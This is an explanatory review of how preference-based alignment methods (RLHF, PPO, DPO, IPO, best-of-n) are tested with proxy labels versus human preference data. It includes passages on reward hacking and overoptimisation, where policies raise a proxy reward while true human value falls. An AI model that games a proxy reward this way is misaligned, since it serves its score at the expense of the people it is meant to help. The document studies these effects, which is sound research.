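# Proxy Preferences and Human Preference Data in Tests of Alignment Methods

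## Preference data, proxies and the three standard test tasks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, it may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, collect comparisons between pairs of answers, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer people chose. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal that guides this last step "at best a proxy objective", and says this is why the optimisation needs restraint.

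Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and for most open-ended questions there is no reference score that shows how good an answer is. Researchers therefore tend to test new training methods in two kinds of setting. In the first, a program such as a sentiment classifier replaces the human judge, or the task is narrow enough that success is fairly easy to recognise. In the second, people have compared answers to whatever users asked. Good results in the first setting matter mainly if they carry over to the second, which they may not.

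### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Each item of preference data consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers sample both responses from the fine-tuned model, show them to a labeller and record the choice. Below, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one.

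A label of this kind only says which response won. To turn it into a quantity that an algorithm can raise, researchers assume that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), its reward, and that a wider gap in reward makes the choice more predictable. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives this assumption its usual form:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

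Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities. Comparisons within a prompt therefore cannot show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

Developers next fit a reward model. They typically take the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the whole model to assign high probability to the labels that people gave. They do this by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset.

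Training then pushes the language model towards responses with high reward. In this role the model goes by the name of policy, written π, and the starting model is the reference policy, π₀. The standard objective is to maximise

average reward − β K

where K is the KL divergence between the two: the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over responses that the policy itself generates. K is zero at the start. If the policy's responses are typically about twenty times as probable as they were under the reference policy, K is close to 3 nats. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The learned reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and a policy without any penalty can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

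This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. If one response has one more unit of reward than another, the formula multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The methods in common use aim for the same result without computing that sum.

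Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) works by trial and error. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the learned reward model scores them. From each score, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty for that response, which is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. It then makes responses that scored better than expected more probable, while limiting how far one update can move the policy. The process repeats with new responses. The expected score usually comes from another learned model, which can be hard to fit, and Rafailov and colleagues point to this as one source of instability.

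Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that the reward becomes β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and it drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss that involves only the policy and the reference policy:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

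Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with the most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of winners and lowered that of losers without this weighting, the model responded to Reddit posts by repeating the word "when" dozens of times. Unlike PPO, DPO generates no responses during training and learns only from the pairs already in the dataset.

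Best-of-n samples n responses to a query, scores each with a learned reward model and returns the highest scorer, without changing the policy's weights. Researchers like it as a baseline because it separates the quality of the reward model from the quality of the optimisation. If best-of-n does well and PPO does badly with the same reward model, the problem is PPO. Best-of-n requires n generations for every query, which makes it impractical for most uses.

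All these methods optimise a target inferred from labels. A poor result can mean that the method optimised badly, or that it optimised well but the target was wrong. To tell which happened, an experimenter has to know the true reward, which is unknown when the labels come from humans.

### The three tasks

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, best-of-n and several simpler baselines on three increasingly open-ended tasks, and reported that DPO matched or beat them.

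The task with a known reward uses IMDb, a dataset of 25,000 training and 25,000 test film reviews. The prompt is the first two to eight tokens of a review (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the policy has to continue it in a positive tone. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used a ready-made sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. Each opening gives six pairs, for a total of about 150,000 preference pairs without human labelling. Because the classifier generated the labels, it is the ground-truth reward. The team also used it to score the trained policies, and could therefore plot the reward–KL frontier, which is the highest reward that each method reaches at each value of K.

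These labels are less noisy than human ones. The continuation with the higher classifier score always wins, even when the scores are almost equal, whereas the Bradley–Terry model would give each continuation a nearly even chance in such a case. This setup allows the most exact measurement, but it departs from the statistical model behind the methods being tested.

The summarisation task uses Reddit posts whose writers added a short summary of their own, tagged "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The filtered dataset holds more than 117,000 of these posts, according to *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024). The preference labels come from an earlier project by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in which annotators read two summaries and chose the better one. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters,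 on these labels, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the human-written ones in the test set. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins.

The dialogue task uses Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which contains about 170,000 conversations between a person and an automated assistant. Each transcript ends with two alternative responses from a language model and a label showing which one the person preferred. The queries range from astrophysics to relationship advice. Rafailov and colleagues had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred responses alone. They tested only on conversations with a single exchange, called "single-turn dialogue". GPT-4 compared the trained model's response with the one the human labeller had preferred and picked the more helpful. The instructions given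 to GPT-4 mentioned helpfulness but not harmlessness, although the dataset covers both.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

Researchers use the word "proxy" for several different shortcuts in these experiments, and failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. A proxy preference is a label on a training pair that comes from a classifier, a reward model or a prompted language model instead of a person. A proxy task is a narrow task that stands in for general helpfulness, whoever does the labelling. A model judge is a language model that replaces the human rater at the end of the experiment, deciding which of two finished responses is better.

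| Task in the DPO paper | Who labels the training pairs | How narrow the task is | Who scores the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb continuation | Sentiment classifier | Very narrow: positive tone | The same classifier |
| TL;DR summarisation | People | Narrow: one kind of text, with the source supplied | Model judge (GPT-4), with a human check |
| HH single-turn dialogue | People | Open-ended | Model judge (GPT-4) |

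Of the three tasks, TL;DR is the one people most often misclassify. It is a proxy task, since summarizing Reddit posts well is a small part of what anyone wants from an assistant, but its labels are human preference data. A result on TL;DR can therefore provide some evidence of how a method handles inconsistent human labellers, which the IMDb experiment cannot. It provides much less evidence about queries where people disagree over what a good answer would look like.

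HH has human labels and open-ended queries, and is often treated as the most realistic of the three tasks. But a language model usually judges the final outputs. The DPO paper's human study, which tested whether GPT-4's verdicts agree with people's, covered only the TL;DR summaries, so the dialogue results rest on GPT-4. Hong and colleagues used Claude 2 to judge both summaries and dialogue, and called human evaluation "prohibitively expensive". So when a method is said to "work on human preferences" because it did well on HH, this normally means that it learned from human labels and that a model judged its outputs favorably.

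Moving from IMDb to HH also changes the base model and the origin of the pairs, which the table leaves out. DPO's standard recipe uses pairs sampled from the reference policy, as the IMDb pairs were. The TL;DR annotators compared summaries from a different, though similarly trained, model, and the HH responses came from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify. If a method does well on IMDb and poorly on HH, human labels are only one possible reason.

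### The protocol in 2026

Researchers have continued to use the three tasks on which Rafailov and colleagues trained their models. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) used all three in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* and described them as common benchmarks. They studied how to correct a large set of unreliable AI labels with a small set of human ones. For each task they took a dataset of preference pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI labeller, and restored the original labels on a fifth of the pairs.

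In their version of the IMDb task, though, they had gpt-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, choose between continuations and treated its choices as the human preferences. A sentiment classifier still scored the trained policies. Because the classifier no longer supplied the labels, a policy that learned gpt-4o-mini's choices perfectly could still lose points wherever the two models disagree, so the score no longer measures only optimisation. On TL;DR and HH, one of their two training methods used the original human labels. The other compares fresh responses during training, which have no human labels, so a language model again supplied the preferences. Results listed under the same dataset name can therefore be based on either human preference data or proxy preferences.

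Win rates need similar care because studies use different baselines. Rafailov and colleagues compared dialogue responses with the one a person had preferred, so 50% means parity with a fairly good answer. Xia and colleagues, like Hong and colleagues, compared theirs with the fine-tuned model they started training from, so 50% means that preference training brought no improvement.

Other recent work uses only some of the three tasks. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept IMDb and TL;DR but replaced HH with a question-answering test in which the supplied evidence contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Sometimes the main reason for choosing a task seems to be habit. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), for example, justifies using IMDb as consistent with prior work, meaning the DPO paper. That is a respectable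 reason, since shared tasks make methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether positive film reviews are a good guide to anything else.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, are more explicit about the purpose of each step. They asked which pairs are worth sending to human labellers when labels are scarce. They started with synthetic problems in which they knew the reward and the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they could compute how far each trained policy fell short of the best possible one. They then moved to IMDb, using a real language model and a classifier that still scored every continuation. There they trained on only 175 comparisons at a time, to see whether choosing pairs carefully helps when labels are few. They finished with HH, where they had a pool of 160,800 human-labelled pairs and no reward function, and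 used GPT-4.1 as the judge. They left out TL;DR, where people supply the labels but the task is still narrow.

Researchers pair the setups because a known reward lets them measure exactly how much a method gains for a given K, but hardly anybody cares about that reward. Human comparisons of open-ended answers are much closer to what developers want from a model, but they provide no true score to check the result against.

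## What theory says a proxy can and cannot reveal

An experimenter who knows the reward can calculate the best result any training method could achieve with it. If the reward differs from what people want, the same calculation shows how badly a policy can serve them while scoring perfectly.

### The best policy under a known reward

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is the average reward minus βK. Divided by β and written as a sum over responses, it becomes

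Σ π(y) [ r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π₀(y)) ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket equals log(π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)). The numerator is not yet a probability, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, gives π*, the exact solution stated earlier, and leaves a constant behind:

(average reward − βK) / β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof. The objective's maximum is β log Z, which π* attains, and any other policy falls short of it by β times its divergence from π*. No policy with the same K as π* can have a higher average reward, since it would beat π* on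 the objective. Varying β therefore traces out the whole reward–KL frontier.

An experimenter with the reward function can approximate the frontier by sampling many responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and weighting each by exp(r/β). An approximation is needed because nobody can list every response a language model might give. It gets worse as K grows, because a few samples end up with nearly all the weight.

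Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. The proxy is a classifier that rewards enthusiasm, and people value only the helpful response.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gushing | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

With β = 1, the weights π₀ exp(r/β) are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739. They sum to 2.326, so the optimal policy for the proxy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last column uses human value as the reward instead, to show the highest human value a policy could have reached at the same K.

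| β | K | Mean proxy reward | Mean human value | Best human value at this K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Proxy reward rises steadily down the table. Human value peaks near K = 0.17 and then falls, and by the last row it is lower than before training. Every policy in the table is on the proxy's frontier, so an experimenter who measured only proxy reward would judge each one optimal. Researchers have also measured this rise and fall, known as overoptimisation, in trained language models.

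The example is artificial, but the possibility of a reversal is general. A proxy is "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that, trivial cases aside, every proxy is hackable when all policies are allowed. Some proxies are not hackable within a limited set of policies, so it matters how far training moves the policy.

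### Three sources of the shortfall

A trained policy can fall short of what people want for three reasons. The reward behind the labels may differ from what people value (label error). Developers have only a finite number of labels, so they may misjudge that reward (estimation error). And the training algorithm may not find the best policy for the reward it is given (optimisation error).

To write this down, let V be the value of a policy to people, after the KL penalty. Let π_H be the best policy for what people value, π_L the best for the reward behind the labels, π_E the best for the reward estimated from the available labels, and π_T the policy that training produces. Then

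V(π_H) − V(π_T) = [V(π_H) − V(π_L)] + [V(π_L) − V(π_E)] + [V(π_E) − V(π_T)]

with label error, estimation error and optimisation error in that order. In a proxy test, the reward behind the labels is also the score, so π_H and π_L are the same policy and label error is zero by construction. The test can measure only the other two. It can also separate them, for instance by training once against the learned reward and once against the true one.

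More data does not remove label error. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) points out that even unlimited proxy labels can at best produce the optimal policy for the proxy. Human labels may also contain error, and that error is unknown. For example, the paper describes raters who prefer longer answers even when those answers are less informative.

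The three terms can also differ in sign. In the example with β = 0.5, an optimiser that got stuck at K = 0.17 would give people 0.47, while one that reached its target would give them 0.33, because optimisation error partly cancels label error. The method that scores higher on the proxy may therefore be worse for people, and a test without label error cannot show this.

Estimation error may not carry over from one setup to the other either. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) extends the analysis of Pukdee and colleagues (2026), who found that this error depends on two properties of the comparisons. A learner can misjudge the reward somewhat and still rank responses correctly if the margin between them is wide, and its estimate of the reward is more accurate if the comparisons link the responses well. The IMDb recipe compares all four continuations of each opening with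 one another, whereas HH has a single pair per conversation. That probably makes the reward easier to learn on IMDb, regardless of who did the labelling.

### How human gain grows under mild optimisation

Measuring label error requires human ratings of responses that the proxy has also scored. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, showed that a modest number of such ratings can forecast what happens when someone optimises the proxy gently. For small K, they proved that

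gain in human value ≈ A√K + BK

The square root comes from the shape of the optimal policy. When 1/β is small, the change in human value is proportional to 1/β and K grows in proportion to 1/β², so the change in human value is proportional to √K.

The coefficient A measures how well the proxy and human value line up under the reference policy. It equals √2 times their correlation times the standard deviation of human value. B measures how the gain bends as the policy concentrates on responses with high proxy scores. If J is human value minus its mean, and z is the proxy reward rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

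B = E[J z²] − ⅔ E[J z] E[z³]

where E is the average under the reference policy. The first term is positive if responses with unusually high or low proxy scores tend to be better than average. The second corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores, which changes how much K it costs to shift the policy by a given amount.

In the three-response example, A is about 0.34 and B is about −0.36. At K = 0.06, the formula predicts a gain of 0.063, and the true gain is 0.061. At K = 0.26, it predicts a gain of 0.080, but the true gain is 0.067. At K = 0.92, it predicts a loss of 0.005, but human value has fallen by 0.068. Choi and colleagues claim accuracy only for small K. They interpret a negative B as a sign that gains are levelling off and do not predict a collapse.

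The example also shows why correlation alone cannot predict whether optimising a proxy will raise human value. If the human values of the flat, helpful and gushing responses were 0.36, 0.09 and 1.82 instead of 0, 1 and 0, their mean, their standard deviation, their correlation with the proxy (0.49) and A would all stay the same, but B would become +0.47. Optimising the same proxy with β = 0.5 would then raise mean human value from 0.40 to 1.16, whereas with the original values it lowers the mean to 0.33. The correlation averages over all responses, most of which are ordinary, while optimisation favours the few that the proxy scores highest.

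Choi and colleagues tested the formula on collections of texts that several people had rated. In most tests, one rater's scores served as the proxy and the average of the others' scores as human value. In another, GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. The team estimated A and B from 30% of the items and forecast the gain on the remaining 70%, for values of K up to 0.10, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They reweighted the existing items by exp(r/β) and calculated how the average human rating changed, without training a model. The table gives results at K = 0.10, in the units of each dataset's ratings.

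| Texts and proxy | Mean gain | Forecast error, A only | Forecast error, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval), human rater | 0.215 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Summaries (SummEval), GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Translations (WMT), human rater | 0.852 | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Stories (OpenMEVA), human rater | 0.333 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Most of the forecast comes from A. The B term typically made up 1% to 13% of it, but including it cut the error at K = 0.10 by 8% to 44%. A forecast that used the consistency of the ratings but ignored how well the proxy matched them did much worse. Its error for the GPT-4o proxy was 0.151, more than double the error from predicting no gain. Consistency among raters makes human value easier to measure, but it is little evidence that the proxy tracks that value.

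These tests cover only very light optimisation. Best-of-2 already gives K = 0.19, and best-of-16 gives 1.8. The method also requires numerical ratings from at least two people per item. Choi and colleagues left single labels and pairwise preferences to future work, so the method does not apply directly to HH, which records one choice per pair.

They did make one check with DPO. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 968 of these pairs and measured the gain with a second reward model not used in training. At an average K of 0.04, the gain was 0.0208. The ideal policy for the first reward model would have gained 0.0420 at the same K, so DPO achieved about half of that gain.

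Both policies had the same proxy as their target, so the gap between them reflects how DPO learned from the pairs, with some mix of estimation and optimisation error. A√K + BK predicted DPO's actual gain poorly, with an average error of 0.0172, compared with 0.0208 for predicting no gain. Choi and colleagues attribute part of this small advantage to errors that cancelled out. The check used no human ratings or newly generated text, since the team estimated the gain by reweighting 32 existing responses to each prompt. It is stronger evidence that DPO can fall far short of the frontier than that the law predicts human approval after training.

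### When proxy labels reduce the need for expert ones

A model can learn something useful from a proxy that is wrong about what people want. Zhu and colleagues asked when a large set of proxy labels can reduce the number of expert labels needed to learn the expert's policy. In their running example, the proxy is a student doctor and the expert is an experienced doctor. Two patients of similar age both report morning headaches. The student blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert suspects something more serious and orders a test. The doctors disagree about treatment but agree that the two patients have the same problem, and this agreement makes the student's labels useful.

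The result rests on four conditions, which concern the best policy for each labeller:

1. The proxy policy responds identically to two prompts exactly when the expert policy does. The student may treat a condition wrongly but must sort patients into the same groups as the expert.
2. Every pattern of responses that the expert policy uses for some prompt also occurs somewhere in the proxy policy. The student knows all the right treatments but may match them to the wrong patients.
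3. A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all these response patterns, and similar patterns have similar coordinates.
4. If the proxy policy responds to two prompts in nearly the same way, the expert policy's responses to them cannot be wildly different.

Under these conditions, the expert policy is the proxy policy with a small correction in the middle. The developers first fit a model to the plentiful proxy labels with the DPO loss, which teaches it to group prompts and to turn each group into a response. They then freeze those parts and use the scarce expert labels to fit an adapter, a small function that reassigns groups to responses. The number of expert labels that Zhu and colleagues can prove sufficient grows faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions is D with the proxy stage. Without it, the number is the dimension of a general-purpose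 representation of prompts, which they assume to be far larger.

The saving could be very large, but the proof assumes that the first stage recovers the shared parts exactly, and the 2024 paper contains no experiments. The conditions are also hard to meet. Zhu and colleagues would not expect crowd workers without medical training to satisfy the first condition for medical questions, and they exclude crowdsourced preferences from the fourth. By this standard, labels from unsuitable annotators can be a worse proxy than labels from a well-chosen substitute.

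The theorem also assumes that the proxy and expert labels share the same kinds of prompts and the same reference policy, and differ only in the reward. IMDb and HH differ in prompts, reference policy and reward, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a method's success on film reviews to carry over to dialogue.

### Labels that never vary

Even when a classifier's labels contain no errors, they can cause a problem that people's labels cause less often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response loses occasionally, and the frequency of those losses is used to estimate the gap in reward between the two responses. If one response always wins, the model fits the labels only if the gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put that gap into the formula for the optimal policy and found that the losing response gets zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer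 restrains the policy.

They discuss deterministic preferences without mentioning classifiers, but the IMDb labels are deterministic too, because the continuation with the higher score always wins. In the three-response example, such labels always rank gushing above helpful and helpful above flat. With β = 2, the classifier's scores lead to a policy at K = 0.06, while the labels alone lead to one that produces only the gushing response, at K = 2.3. The labels record the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so collecting more labels does not bring the fitted reward closer to the classifier's.

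Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the effect in toy problems. They trained DPO on three comparisons that put three responses in a consistent order, and it gave all the probability to the top response at every β they tried. They suggest that PPO-based training is less affected in practice, because reward models tend to underfit and never reach the infinite values. If so, a comparison of DPO and PPO on classifier labels partly tests how labels that never vary affect each method.

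Human data has a milder version of the same problem. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labels on that pair will all agree about half the time, and a single label always makes the preference look certain. But people label similar pairs inconsistently, and a model that has to fit all of those labels should end up with moderate rewards. A classifier's labels lack this inconsistency, however many pairs it labels. An experimenter can add it by converting the classifier's scores into Bradley–Terry probabilities and drawing each label at random from those probabilities, much as Han and colleagues did in their synthetic problems.

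Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead proposed a new training method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which pushes the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). If two responses start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 0.1, while DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

IPO's control is also incomplete, however. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss restrains the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not the probability of either one. Probability can still move to responses that appear in no pair, and *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that K can then grow without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution only if the pairs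 cover every response the reference policy might give, and no real dataset of open-ended dialogue comes close to covering them all.

### Labels pooled from people who disagree

Human labels depart from the Bradley–Terry model in a different way, because they come from people with different tastes, while the model assumes one reward function with some noise around it. Even if each person chooses honestly, the reward fitted to the pooled labels can be a poor guide to what serves them on average. Annotators disagree about many of the answers in datasets such as HH.

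*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how far a trained policy can fall short of the best achievable average value for users. In its model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on those values. A number s sets how strongly the choices depend on the difference in value. With s = 5, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Distortion is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average value, in the worst case over all possible user populations.

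Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that s is 5 and that one user in five values one response at 1 and every alternative at 0, while the rest value that response at 0 and every alternative at 0.1. Against any alternative, the response wins 99% of the minority's comparisons and 38% of the majority's, or 50% overall. The alternatives also split evenly with one another, so all the responses look equally good in the data. But the minority's favourite has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each alternative. The probability that a user picks a response cannot exceed 100%, so the minority's strong preference affects the data little more than a moderate one would.

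Gölz and colleagues proved that, if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 2.5 when s is 5. Unlimited data does not help. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a KL limit, their worst case is at least about s when s is large, or twice the unavoidable loss. With a KL limit it can grow exponentially in s.

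The exponential case requires a mismatch between the compared responses and the ones the policy is likely to give. Gölz and colleagues describe three responses, A, B and C. The majority loves A, mildly likes B and has no use for C, while a tiny minority wants only C. Nearly all the comparisons involve A. B almost always loses to A, and C loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it, so the fitted reward ranks C above B. This misranking does harm because the policy cannot move to A, which the reference policy hardly ever produces and the KL limit keeps out of reach. Training then picks C over B, even though B is far better on average.

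It is an open question whether anything this bad can happen when the compared responses come from the reference policy. In the DPO experiments, the responses came from the reference policy for IMDb but not for TL;DR or HH. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem in this analysis. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in a head-to-head vote, and its worst-case loss equals the unavoidable loss wherever the compared responses come from.

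All these figures describe worst cases in populations built to be difficult, and they do not estimate how much harm pooling does on real data. However, a sentiment classifier applies only one set of preferences, so a test that relies on one has no distortion to detect. Human win rates can also miss distortion, because they count votes in the same way as the training data does. Gölz and colleagues note that the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, could in principle be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. In the one-in-five example, a policy that always gave the minority's favourite would have a win rate of 50% against any other response, despite being worth two and a half times as much to the average user.

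## Controlled experiments with a known reward

Researchers used sentiment classifiers in place of human labellers well before DPO existed. They later extended the idea to open-ended instructions, using a large reward model as the labeller.

### A classifier as the labeller

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave a language model passages of 32 to 64 tokens from a collection of books and trained it to continue each one for 24 tokens in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds that a text is positive, as estimated by a classifier they trained on Amazon reviews. A simulated labeller compared continuations and always picked the one with the highest reward.

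To find out how many of these choices PPO needs, the team trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in two ways, aiming for a K of 8 nats in both. The first policy was trained on the classifier's score directly, and the second on the score of a reward model fitted to a limited number of the labeller's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the second policy did nearly as well as the first, so estimation error was small.

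Because the team knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible policy by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million training continuations, the number they used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of this optimum because of optimisation error. Longer training closed most of the gap.

Rafailov and colleagues compared methods against a known reward in 22 training runs with GPT-2-large on the IMDb task. They varied how far each method let the policy move. PPO's target K was 3, 6, 9 or 12, and DPO's β was 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's K and its average classifier score on test prompts. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every K. It also beat PPO runs that used the classifier's score instead of a learned reward.

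In the runs with the true reward, PPO had the exact score of every continuation it generated, while DPO had only the order of pairs sampled before training began. DPO's results were still above PPO's, so PPO must have fallen short of the frontier, and a poor reward model cannot have been the cause. To give PPO a fair chance, Rafailov and colleagues ran both an off-the-shelf version and one with normalised rewards and further tuning. Still, Ziegler and colleagues' PPO policies got close to the computed optimum on a similar task, so the result probably reflects these implementations more than a limit of the algorithm. Computing the optimum on IMDb would also show how close DPO came to it.

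The comparison gives little evidence of how well either method learns from people. A method that optimises well on one classifier's consistent labels may still be worse at learning from inconsistent labels on another model's responses, such as the labels in HH.

A high classifier score also doesn't guarantee that people will like the text. Ziegler and colleagues expected that maximising their classifier's score without a KL penalty would produce incoherent continuations, so they used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Even then, people usually preferred continuations from a policy trained on human labels. Rafailov and colleagues chose a larger classifier and a larger language model than the defaults because the default rewards were somewhat inaccurate and the text was poor. They could notice these problems by reading the output. But when an experiment treats the classifier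 as the ground truth, text that the classifier wrongly scores highly still counts as a success.

### A reward model in the role of people

Sentiment is a narrow target, and most of what users ask for has no ready-made classifier. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a gold reward model, which can score a response to almost any instruction. They wanted to measure overoptimisation precisely, which takes far more labels than they could afford to buy from people. Their experiment had five steps:

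1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters on answers that people had written to a broad range of instructions. This model served as the reference policy.
2. The policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold reward model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs, of which the team kept 10% for testing.
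3. They fitted learned reward models of different sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels.
4. They optimised the policy against one learned reward model at a time, using best-of-n or PPO. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
5. They scored the resulting responses with both the learned and the gold reward model.

For best-of-n, K depends only on the number of samples: K = log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing from 1,000 responses gives a K of 5.9, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly exponentially with K. PPO can move much further from the reference policy.

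With both methods, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the gold reward well. In the table, a and b are fitted constants that differ between the methods (the paper calls them α and β). The reference policy has a gold reward of zero. The last three rows follow from the formulas by calculus.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning (PPO) |
|---|---|---|
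| Gain in gold reward | a√K − bK | √K (a − b log √K) |
| K at the peak | a² / 4b² | exp(2a/b − 2) |
| Gain at the peak | a² / 4b | b exp(a/b − 1) |
| K at which the gain is gone | 4 times K at the peak | 7.4 times K at the peak |

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 standard deviations of the gold reward, when K is 6.25. Reaching that K takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The PPO formula must be wrong near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite, but Gao and colleagues found that the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

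The best-of-n formula has the same form as Choi and colleagues' A√K + BK, with A equal to a and B equal to −b. Choi and colleagues derived theirs for small K, whereas Gao and colleagues chose theirs because it fitted the data. They chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it with up to 60,000 samples, and it still predicted the gold reward. The small-K derivation does not guarantee that two terms are enough at K = 10, so the formula's success there is an experimental finding about Gao and colleagues' models.

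As the learned reward model grew, b fell smoothly for both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. For PPO, the same value of a fitted every model size. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, learned models of every size did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped considerably, but training on the same labels four times did not help.

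Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion. The gold reward peaked at nearly the same K for both policies, and the gap between the learned and gold rewards was almost the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. However, they tested only two policy sizes.

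They also found that K is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. PPO used far more K than best-of-n for a similar gain. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. A reward–KL frontier still shows which method gives more reward for a given K, but two methods at the same K may be at very different stages of overoptimisation.

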